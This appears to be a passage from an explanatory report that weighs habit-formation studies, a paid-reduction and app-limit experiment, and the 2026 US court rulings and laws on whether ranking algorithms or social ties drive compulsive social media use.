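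The habitual posters did not know how little reactions affected them. They said they cared about feedback at least as much as other people did, and expected to post sooner after getting it. Heavy users may therefore give sincere but mistaken answers when surveyed about why they stay on a platform.

The finding fits the Cambridge model of Twitter posting as a mixture of reward learning and habit, but it doesn't prove that cues control frequent posters. A woman who announces her choir's rehearsals every day will also post on schedule however many likes she gets, because she has a good reason to post.

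### What happened when Facebook changed its layout

A redesign changes the cues on a site, so it should disrupt people who post out of habit. On 20 April 2007, Facebook added a box for users to say what they were doing and gave friends' posts more prominence. Anderson and Wood compared 5,319 users' posts in the month before and the month after. In their fitted model, the gaps between posts became about 10 per cent shorter for someone who had been posting once a week, but about 43 per cent longer for someone who had been posting daily. Frequent posters returned to their earlier rates over the following months, as expected if they had formed new associations with the new layout.

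The figure for daily posters is less reliable than it looks because it extends a trend from much less active people. The average user had posted about 15 times in the previous six months, while a daily poster would have posted 180 times, more than eight standard deviations above that average. The study also had no control group that kept the old layout, although the researchers found no similar pattern around a date a month later, when they assumed nothing had changed.

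Their earlier analysis of a July 2008 redesign, covering 9,469 Facebook users, found the same pattern. People who had posted more than 95 times in six months slowed their posting, while the rest posted faster.

Anderson and Wood, who also found that many Instagram users overestimate their addiction, see the 2008 result as evidence that heavy use is usually a habit. In USC Dornsife's *No, you are not addicted to your digital device*, they write that users disrupted by the redesign did not show the cravings expected with addiction. But the data covered only posts, so we can't tell from it whether people who posted less craved Facebook or still spent hours reading it.

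Most people spend far more time scrolling than posting, but these studies did not measure scrolling. The dissertation *Beyond Active and Passive Social Media Use* extends the approach to Twitter and attributes both frequent scrolling and frequent posting to habit.

### A stock of past use

Economists usually describe a habit as a stock that use fills up and time drains. In the model of Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, the stock changes from one period to the next like this:

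next period's stock = ρ × (current stock + current use)

The number ρ (rho) is between 0 and 1, and a higher value means the habit fades more slowly. The larger the habit stock, the more a person wants to use the platform.

As an invented example, suppose ρ is 0.5 and a woman has long spent 60 minutes a day on Instagram. Her stock stays at 60, because half of (60 + 60) is 60. She then cuts her use to 30 minutes a day and keeps it there.

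| Period | Stock at the start | Minutes of use a day | Stock at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| First period after | 60 | 30 | 45 |
| Second period after | 45 | 30 | 37.5 |
| Third period after | 37.5 | 30 | 33.75 |

The stock keeps falling towards 30. The first period is the hardest, because she is using Instagram for half as long but wants it as much as ever. If she stops trying after the second period, her use will rise again, but at first it will be lower than it used to be, because her stock is 37.5 instead of 60.

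The model explains unwanted use by adding temptation. When the woman plans her evening, she weighs Instagram against sleep and chooses 30 minutes. When the evening comes, each minute seems worth slightly more than it did in the plan, so she stays for 50. The extra 20 minutes are her self-control gap. They also add to her stock, so she will want more tomorrow.

She may fail to foresee this because she underestimates how tempted she will be, which economists call naivety, or because she ignores how tonight's use will affect what she wants later, which they call projection bias.

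### Paying people to use less, and letting them set limits

Allcott and colleagues tested the model between March and July 2020 on 1,933 American adults recruited through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Participants installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. At the start, they averaged 153 minutes a day on these six.

The researchers offered a random quarter of participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of the six apps over three weeks. Participants found out about the offer three weeks before it began.

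| Period | Difference from people without the offer, minutes a day |
|---|---|
| Three weeks before the payments | −5 |
| Three weeks of payments | −56 |
| First three weeks after | −19 |
| Next three weeks | −12 |

While participants were paid to cut back, their use fell by 39 per cent. After the payments stopped, it rose gradually towards its old level over several weeks, whereas people without a habit would have returned to their old level immediately.

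People who understood the habit and acted on that knowledge would have started cutting down before the payments began, to make the paid weeks easier. According to the model, fully forward-looking people would have cut about 16 minutes a day in advance. Participants cut only about 2 minutes a day in the second half of the waiting period, even though they knew about the habit. When researchers asked, they correctly predicted that their use would stay lower after the payments ended.

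The researchers also let a random 60 per cent of participants set a daily time limit for each app. A new limit took effect the next day, so people set it before they felt the temptation. Once they reached a limit, some could extend it immediately, some had to wait 2, 5 or 20 minutes, and some could not extend it at all.

Setting limits was optional, but 89 per cent of people set at least one that would have reduced their earlier use, and 78 per cent still had one in the last three weeks. Over 12 weeks, people who could set limits used the six apps for 22 minutes a day (16 per cent) less than people who could not. On average, they were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the option for three weeks, whereas people with perfect self-control would not pay for a tool that blocks their own apps.

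Participants who received neither the payment nor the limits underestimated their future use by about 6 minutes a day, even though the researchers had just reminded them how much they had been using the apps. This suggests they were only slightly naive about their future use.

Both treatments also reduced symptoms of compulsive use. People were less likely to report losing sleep because of their phones or using them longer than they intended. The payments raised general wellbeing slightly, by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly through better concentration. The effect of the limits on wellbeing was smaller and could have been due to chance.

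### Where the 31 per cent comes from

Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of the use they studied. This figure combines the effect of the limits with the habit they found using the payments, and it is larger than the reduction that the limits produced in any group in the experiment.

In the first three weeks, the limits reduced use by 24.3 minutes a day. The researchers assume that the limits removed all temptation, so they treat this reduction as the immediate effect of temptation. Payments of $2.50 an hour cut use by 56 minutes, so a payment of $1.09 an hour would have cut it by about as much as the limits did.

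The fall from 56 to 19 to 12 minutes implies that ρ is about 0.30 over three weeks, so real habits faded faster than in the example above. It also implies that each extra minute in the stock raises daily use by about 1.15 minutes.

With these values, permanently cutting daily use by one minute lowers the stock by 0.43 minutes, which reduces app use by another 0.49 minutes. That second reduction lowers the stock again, which takes off another 0.24 minutes, and so on. The original 24.3 minutes grow to about 48, which is 31 per cent of 153.

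Roughly half of the estimate comes from what people did when they had limits, and the rest comes from a forecast about habit. The forecast doesn't fit the later weeks well. Under the model, the effect of the limits should have grown from 24 minutes a day in the first three weeks to about 41 by the fourth three-week period, but it shrank to 19 minutes a day in the last week. Allcott and colleagues note this mismatch and suggest that people's motivation to use the limits may have faded faster than their habit did. That is possible, but 16 per cent is a safer figure for what the experiment measured.

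The true share could also be higher. People often extended their limits, so the limits probably did not remove all temptation. Weighting the sample to resemble American adults raises the estimate too. But about half of the time people saved with limits went to other apps on their phones, so their total phone use fell by less than the headline figure. The model also assumes that use changes linearly with price and that the stock loses the same fraction every period. Three weeks at a single price cannot really test either assumption.

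### How large the self-control gap is

The experiment offers several measures of this gap.

| Measure | Average gap |
|---|---|
| What people said they would ideally cut | About 20 per cent of all phone use |
| What their limits would have cut from earlier use | 53 minutes a day, all apps |
| What the limits actually cut | 22 minutes a day, six apps |
| What the model predicts in the long run | 48 minutes a day, six apps |

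The second figure is much higher than the third mainly because people extended their limits when they reached them. Someone who sets a 30-minute limit on Monday and extends it on Tuesday might be giving in to temptation, or might have a good reason, such as a long message from a friend. The true figure is probably between the two.

The self-control gap also varies widely between people. In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief based on the same experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) put the modelled gap at less than 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. A person in the first group has a self-control gap but is very unlikely to be a compulsive user. Even in the second group, some people may lose the time from an idle evening, without harm to sleep, work or relationships. The 31 per cent is a share of minutes, so it does not directly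 measure how many people use these apps compulsively.

The average gap amounts to a small loss, about 22 cents per person a day by the original paper's estimate. That is plausible for someone who wastes a little time most evenings, but it would seem too low for the student in Taiwan who missed half a semester.

Other studies suggest that media use often conflicts with people's plans. *SwitchTube* (2026) cites research in which people reported failing to resist television, social media and other media 76 per cent of the time, more often than any other temptation. Work cited in *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) found that more than half of social media sessions conflicted with another important goal. Neither figure reflects how long people spent, so one minute on Instagram while writing an essay counts as a conflict just as an hour does.

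### Newer evidence from 2025 and 2026

The 2026 brief reuses the 2020 data, so it is not an independent test, but it reports that the main effects were similar among participants under 30. The experiment included nobody under 18 and took place before short-video feeds had spread across most platforms. If those feeds are harder to resist, the gap may now be larger.

The Danish trial of pauses and planning prompts adds newer evidence about teenagers. *Disrupting Digital Habits Among Danish Adolescence* says the trial aimed to restore a moment of decision when people open an app, which is how one would try to interrupt a habit driven by cues. The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority reports that the interventions halved social media sessions during school hours, but the teenagers remained as satisfied with social media as before. If they had valued most of the sessions they lost, their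 satisfaction should have fallen. This supports the idea that many visits are automatic and bring little benefit, although a general question about satisfaction could miss a small loss.

Research on students also suggests that cues matter. According to *Before You Scroll Again*, one study found that students with good self-control did better academically because of how they used their phones and whether they habitually put them where they wouldn't conflict with studying, not because they spent less time on them. A student who leaves her phone in another room, for example, doesn't have to resist using it.

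Allcott and colleagues are now using their 2020 data to study how long people should have to wait before extending a time limit on an app. If temptation passes within a few minutes, a short delay could protect people almost as well as a strict limit, while still letting them use the app when they need to.

The payment experiment also shows that people have some control over their habits, since a payment of $2.50 an hour cut use by 39 per cent. People may have resisted the urge each time, or removed cues, for example by moving the apps off their home screens. These two methods would have different implications for treatment, but the published results do not distinguish between them.

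### Whether ranking or community formed the habit

Both ranking and community can make people repeat an act until it becomes automatic, so habit research doesn't favour either explanation of compulsive use. Anderson and Wood list likes, friendships and posts that an algorithm has chosen to suit the user among the rewards that build habits. A student who checked a bulletin board after every class in 1998 could have formed the same kind of habit as one who opens TikTok after every class today.

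One cause can also form a habit that later increases the effect of the other. For example, someone might have joined Facebook in 2005 to keep up with classmates and gotten used to opening it whenever she was bored. By 2025 her classmates had stopped posting, but she still opened the site when she was bored, and a ranked feed of strangers' videos kept her there for half an hour. An experiment that removed the ranking would detect only its effect on the length of her visits, and one that removed her few remaining friends might detect nothing, even though the community had formed the habit.

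The habit stock may partly consist of relationships with other people. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge that the payments' lasting effect could come from friendships that weakened while people were using the apps less. A man who posts nothing for three weeks comes back to fewer replies. Ranking could produce a similar effect, because a recommender with little recent data on him may be worse at predicting what he wants. In both cases he would use the app less after the payments ended, and the drop would count as habit in the model even if his own desires had not changed.

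This makes short experiments on ranking hard to interpret. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that changes people undergo over years on a platform may not reverse within weeks of their leaving it. *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (2026) grew out of a paper whose title said that small effects in experiments are compatible with large effects in the real world.

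The habit-stock model gives a rough idea of how much of an effect a short experiment could miss. With the estimates from 2020, a permanent change that makes an app less tempting has about half of its eventual effect in the first three weeks, and its average effect over the first twelve weeks is about 71 per cent of the eventual one. If the same were true of ranking, the 21 per cent fall in time spent in the three-month chronological feed experiment would eventually have become about 29 per cent, a meaningful but not dramatic difference.

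A habit driven by cues could last much longer than this calculation implies, because each time the woman opens Facebook out of boredom, she strengthens the link between the two. Without ranking, her visits may get shorter but stay just as frequent, like those of the Oxford students who kept opening Facebook after their newsfeeds had disappeared. Even a year without ranking might not show how she would have behaved if she had never had it. Randomly assigning new users to a ranked or chronological feed on the day they join would avoid this problem, at least for people without a habit from another app.

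But short experiments can also overestimate the effect of a chronological feed. When Facebook's 2007 redesign disrupted frequent posters, they were back to normal within months. If a chronological feed looks unfamiliar, heavy users may cut down for a few weeks only because their usual cues have changed, and researchers could mistake this for an effect of removing the ranking.

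## What courts and regulators have decided about the cause

In 2026, American juries and judges had to decide whether platforms cause compulsive use, although nobody had run the experiment that would isolate the effect of ranking algorithms. The laws they applied also make some causes much easier to blame than others.

Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act generally bars courts from holding a platform liable as the publisher of what its users post. The First Amendment also protects many of a company's choices about which speech to present. A girl who watches Instagram compulsively therefore has little chance of winning a lawsuit over the videos themselves, and has to argue that something Meta built kept her watching. The New Mexico Department of Justice says it deliberately challenged how Meta designed and maintained its products rather than suing the company as a publisher.

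A platform is usually not liable for what its users write, so lawyers have a reason to blame its design even if they suspect that other users did more of the harm. As a result, courts rarely consider the community explanation in these cases.

Autoplay and infinite scroll are clearly the company's own work, but ranking is harder to classify because a ranked feed is also a selection of other people's posts. In 2024 a federal appeals court allowed claims over a dangerous "challenge" video that TikTok's algorithm had promoted to a ten-year-old. The court reasoned that the algorithm was TikTok's own expressive activity, whereas a judge in Los Angeles gave jurors nearly the opposite instruction.

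### The Los Angeles verdict

The first test case to reach a jury concerned a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M. She began using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9, and testified that she was on social media "all day long" as a child, according to PBS's *Instagram and YouTube found liable in landmark social media addiction trial*. She blamed features including infinite scroll, constant notifications, autoplay and algorithmic recommendations, according to *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial, leaving Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, as defendants.

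AEI's *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict Is Troubling*, a critical essay from an American think tank, quotes the jury instructions. Jurors could not find a company liable for allowing other people's content on its platform or for "recommending any third-party content" to K.G.M. They could, however, find it liable for harm from the platform's design or operation, such as infinite scroll on Instagram and autoplay on YouTube.

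On 25 March 2026 the jury found both companies negligent. In Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026), jurors also found that Meta's negligence in "the design or operation of Instagram" was a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M. In California, a substantial factor is one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than trivial, but it need not be the only or largest cause. By this standard, ranking and community could both be substantial factors in the same person's compulsive use.

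None of the seven questions on the verdict form mentions a feature or a type of harm, so one juror might have blamed autoplay for K.G.M.'s lost sleep while another blamed notifications for her anxiety. The verdict is therefore weak evidence about any single feature. It is weakest about ranking, because the jury instructions ruled out liability for recommending other people's posts.

According to MLex, a legal news service, the jury deliberated for nine days and split 10 to 2. It awarded $3 million in compensatory damages and $3 million in punitive damages, and assigned 70 per cent of each to Meta and 30 per cent to YouTube. These percentages divide the damages between the two remaining defendants. They don't mean that Instagram caused 70 per cent of K.G.M.'s problems, and they can't be compared with the shares that an experiment would assign to ranking and community.

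On 9 June, Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to order a new trial, according to Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026). She found "substantial evidence" that design features had caused K.G.M.'s harms, including social media addiction, regardless of what content K.G.M. viewed, according to the ruling quoted in MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*. Meta appealed in July, according to Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), and Google had said it would appeal too.

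Los Angeles Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025) let K.G.M.'s case go to trial. As evidence of cause, Kuhl relied partly on K.G.M.'s testimony that infinite scroll had harmed her and that autoplay had contributed to her addiction. An expert witness added that features like these can cause such harms in general. Courts have to rely on testimony like K.G.M.'s, but users sometimes misjudge what drives them, as Anderson and Wood found with habitual posters on Facebook.

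### Why one person's case doesn't settle the cause for everyone

K.G.M. was not a typical user, but a jury could rightly decide that Instagram's design harmed her, however common or rare such harm is among users.

Civil juries also decide what is more likely than not, so even if every verdict is correct, the share of plaintiffs who win can differ from the share who were harmed by the platform's design. Suppose 100 people sue, and in each case there is a 60 per cent chance that the harm would not have happened without the design. Juries should find for all 100, although about 40 would have come to the same harm anyway. If the chance were 45 per cent, all 100 should lose, although about 45 would not have been harmed without the design.

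People who believe a platform harmed them have the most reason to sue, so the plaintiffs are not a random sample of users. Roughly 1,600 cases were pending in California at the time of the verdict, according to Scientific American's *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed*. The verdict does not set a precedent for the other cases, though it presumably made the companies more willing to settle.

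### New Mexico's two decisions

New Mexico's case against Meta covered the whole state and had two parts. On 24 March, a jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times, which came to $375 million at the maximum penalty of $5,000 each. Jurors had to estimate how many people under 18 used the platform because they were not properly informed of its risks, or would have stayed away if they had been. That estimate concerns what Meta disclosed, and a company can mislead people about a risk even if no one knows which feature creates it.

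Judge Bryan Biedscheid of New Mexico's First Judicial District Court then held a second trial, without a jury. In his *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* of 6 August 2026, he ruled that Meta had substantially contributed to a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the rights of the general public. He found that autoplay, infinite scroll, like counts and push notifications made the product, for many, "irresistibly compelling to start scrolling and very difficult to stop". He ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, mainly for treating young people.

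Zachary Ward, a health science expert who testified for the state, gave the main statistical evidence. Ward estimated that 21 per cent of New Mexicans aged 11 to 17 with a mental health concern would not have had it without social media. For those sleeping less than eight hours, the figure was 15 per cent.

These estimates cover social media as a whole, so they can't separate the effect of ranking from that of friends, or Instagram's effect from TikTok's. They also rest largely on a 2023 survey of students. A teenager who already sleeps badly may pick up a phone because she is awake, and Ward's adjustments for other factors in the survey can't fully rule that out. Meta's experts testified that existing studies do not definitively establish that social media causes mental health problems. Biedscheid thought they took too narrow a view of the evidence, and noted that none of them regularly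 treats patients. Treating patients helps in recognising compulsive use, but helps little in estimating how many people would have been well without Instagram.

He also relied on the US Surgeon General's 2023 advisory, which says that features that maximise engagement have the potential to encourage excessive use. Techdirt's *New Mexico Judge Appoints Himself Meta’s New Product Manager* objects that "potential" leaves open whether these features do so, and how often. This is a fair criticism of the advisory, but it is too strong if applied to the evidence in general, because the Netflix trial found that autoplay can prolong viewing.

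### An order that left the feed alone

Although Biedscheid held several features responsible, he restricted only some of them. For users under 18 in New Mexico, the order requires Meta to:

- stop push notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and during school hours, except urgent alerts and messages from people the user is connected to;
- hide like counts unless a parent agrees to show them;
- limit use to 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram.

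Meta can keep infinite scroll, autoplay and its ranking algorithm. New teenage users will see information screens on topics such as how to reset their recommendations, but the judge granted "no abatement relief" on the design of the algorithms.

He did write that recommendations can create harmful feedback loops, and he agreed with the state that they combine with the other features to encourage addictive use. But he declined to restrict them because changing how Meta presents posts could violate the First Amendment and Section 230, and because an order binding only Meta could badly damage it while its competitors carried on as before. He also found the state's proposals for the algorithm too vague to enforce.

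The time limit of 90 hours a month is generous. It allows about three hours a day on Meta's two apps, nearly as much as the teenagers in the Danish trial spent on all social media combined. The limit would affect the heaviest users, such as the top 1 per cent of New Mexico's teenagers on Facebook, who spend at least 290 minutes a day there, but it would not help someone who keeps failing to stop after two hours.

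Biedscheid's reasoning gives some support to both explanations of compulsive use. He exempted WhatsApp, which doesn't recommend content or people. This might suggest that recommendations are the problem, though his main concern in exempting it was adults who prey on children, and some people do report problematic use of WhatsApp. Teachers complained most about Instagram, even though American teenagers use YouTube and TikTok more. He explained this by saying that Facebook and Instagram are "unique in their emphasis on interpersonal relationships", which is close to the community explanation.

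*A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) reports that Meta has said it will appeal and that it has no deadline for introducing the changes.

### Settlements without an answer

A third trial might have tested the evidence more fully, but Meta settled before it finished. In 2023, 29 states sued Meta, alleging that it built infinite scroll, push notifications and recommendation algorithms to keep children on its apps (TechSpot, *Meta agrees to pay up to $18 billion to end trial*). The trial opened in Oakland in August 2026. Meta agreed to settle on 26 August, before Mark Zuckerberg was due to testify (Associated Press, *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). The deal covers claims by 47 states and requires Meta to pay nearly $17 billion and add child-safety measures (Clausen and Fernandez, *Meta agrees to settle social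 media addiction case for up to $16.8B*, 2026).

The second Los Angeles test case ended the same way. Meta settled on 30 October during jury selection (Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*). Snap settled on 2 November, which ended the trial (Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*).

Settlements are poor evidence about the causes of compulsive use because nobody has to decide which features mattered, or whether any did. A company confident of its case might still settle to avoid a small chance of a very large award, or to keep its chief executive off the witness stand.

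### What the company documents contain

The trials made internal research public. Some of the documents report measurements, while others record what employees believed. These are the main documents on compulsive use in the New Mexico judgment.

| Meta document | Content | What kind of evidence it is |
|---|---|---|
| Report, 2018 | Describes autoplay, endless scroll and low-value notifications as "addictive-like" | Staff's assessment of the features |
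| Presentation on teenagers, May 2020 | An arrow leads from fewer notifications to fewer sessions, and another to less time spent | A claim about an effect, without its size |
| "Late Night Use", August 2022 | 18.3% of weekly teenage Instagram users show behaviour associated with problematic use; 7.4% use it at hours likely to displace sleep | A measure of how common the problem is |
| "Youth Well-being", June 2023 | Younger users report the most interference with their lives; engagement plays an especially large part in ranking for teenagers | A survey result and a description of the ranking |

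Only the presentation from May 2020 states what would happen if Meta changed a feature. The judgment does not describe any test supporting the presentation's arrows, and Meta's year-long experiment on Facebook eventually found the opposite effect. Both could be right, because the presentation was about teenagers on Instagram and might describe only the first few weeks after a change.

The 18.3 per cent figure is worrying, but it doesn't identify a cause. Instagram's teenage users have friends, notifications and a ranked feed all at once, so the figure fits any of these being the main cause. The remark about ranking for teenagers is more specific. It is evidence that Meta ranked their feeds for engagement, but not that the ranking made them lose control.

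The Reels experiment from the Federal Trade Commission's antitrust case is a stronger test, but it didn't isolate the effect of ranking either.

Remarks by employees deserve less weight as evidence of cause. A Meta employee wrote "We're basically pushers" about social media, a remark The Markup used as a headline. It may help to show what the company knew, but it doesn't show that the employee had tested anything. In a 2020 chat, an employee wrote that the "People You May Know" feature was responsible for 80 per cent of connections between adults and minors that broke the rules. That is evidence that a recommender can put children in touch with dangerous strangers, which is a serious harm but a different one from compulsive use.

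### Can design be separated from content?

Critics of the verdicts think the courts are relying on a distinction between design and content that doesn't exist. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) imagines an Instagram with the same infinite scroll, autoplay, recommendations and notifications, but where every post is a video of paint drying. Nobody would be addicted to it, so Techdirt concludes that these features do nothing without the content. Reason's *A Jury Hit Meta With a $375 Million Verdict* (2026) makes the same argument and regards lawsuits over design as attacks on speech.

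The thought experiment shows that compulsive use requires content people want to see, but design could still contribute to it and be blamed for it. To test whether design contributes, one would keep the content and remove a feature. Schaffner and colleagues did this with autoplay on Netflix, and people watched less.

Kuhl answered similarly in 2025, writing that courts have repeatedly refused to grant immunity merely because the harm would not have happened without someone else's content. But her later statement that the features harmed K.G.M. regardless of content is too strong if taken literally, because K.G.M. would not have spent her childhood scrolling through content that didn't interest her. A more defensible claim is that the features prolong use across the ordinary range of things people watch.

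Techdirt's argument is much stronger against ranking than against autoplay. Researchers can switch off autoplay and leave every video in place, but they can't change a ranking without changing which posts people see. Ranking affects people largely through the content it selects. If a feed keeps a boy awake by selecting football clips he can't resist, it makes little sense to ask whether the ranking or the clips kept him up.

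Judges have disagreed about which features can be separated from content. Kuhl treated infinite scroll and autoplay as design that a jury could consider separately from content. Biedscheid treated both, along with recommendations, as closely tied to content, and restricted only notifications and like counts. These are legal judgments about speech, so they provide little evidence about which features are hardest to resist.

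Some critics worry more about the remedies. Eric Goldman, a law professor quoted in Platformer's *Can you have child safety and Section 230, too?*, says redesigned platforms may help some victims but will almost certainly harm other communities that depend on social media and had no voice in the trial. That could be true even if ranking is a major cause of compulsive use, because the same recommender that keeps one person up all night might give a teenager in a small town her only contact with people who share her illness.

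### What lawmakers and regulators count as addictive

Legislators have to define what they are restricting, though they don't have to prove what harmed a particular person. In 2024, New York and California passed laws that bar platforms from giving minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. Both laws define a feed as addictive, with some exceptions, if it selects or prioritises users' posts based on information about the user or their device.

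Under this definition, the cause is personalisation. A chronological feed of followed accounts doesn't count as addictive, even if it scrolls forever. Neither does the front page of Hacker News, which is the same for everyone, although some readers lock themselves out of the site. A feed that used a teenager's history to help her stop at bedtime would probably count, because the definition doesn't depend on whether the ranking is designed to increase engagement. Both laws restrict overnight notifications separately.

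The European Commission took a broader view in its preliminary findings on TikTok in 2026, which cover interface features as well as the recommender.

| Rule | What it treats as addictive | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New York's SAFE for Kids Act | Personalised feeds | Takes effect 180 days after the attorney general issues final rules, proposed in September 2025 |
| California's Senate Bill 976 | Personalised feeds | In September 2025 an appeals court declined to block the feed restrictions as a whole, but blocked a rule on hiding like counts |
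| European Commission's findings on TikTok | Scrolling, autoplay, notifications and the recommender together | Preliminary; TikTok can respond before any final decision |

The appeals court in the California case blocked a rule on like counts similar to one that Judge Biedscheid later ordered in New Mexico. The court thought the rule regulated content, while Biedscheid considered like counts one of the features least connected with content.

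If ranking is the main cause of compulsive use, the American laws address it fairly directly. If the interface matters as much, a platform could comply and leave that cause in place by offering an endless chronological feed. The European approach would cover both possibilities, but it doesn't show which feature matters most. Sonia Livingstone, a professor at the London School of Economics, told Huamani and Schuettler that the evidence for each feature will look weaker when researchers test it alone, because the combination is what affects children. This is plausible and fits the way ranking and community could strengthen each other. But the claim needs its own test, because researchers would also find weak results for single features if the features did little even together.
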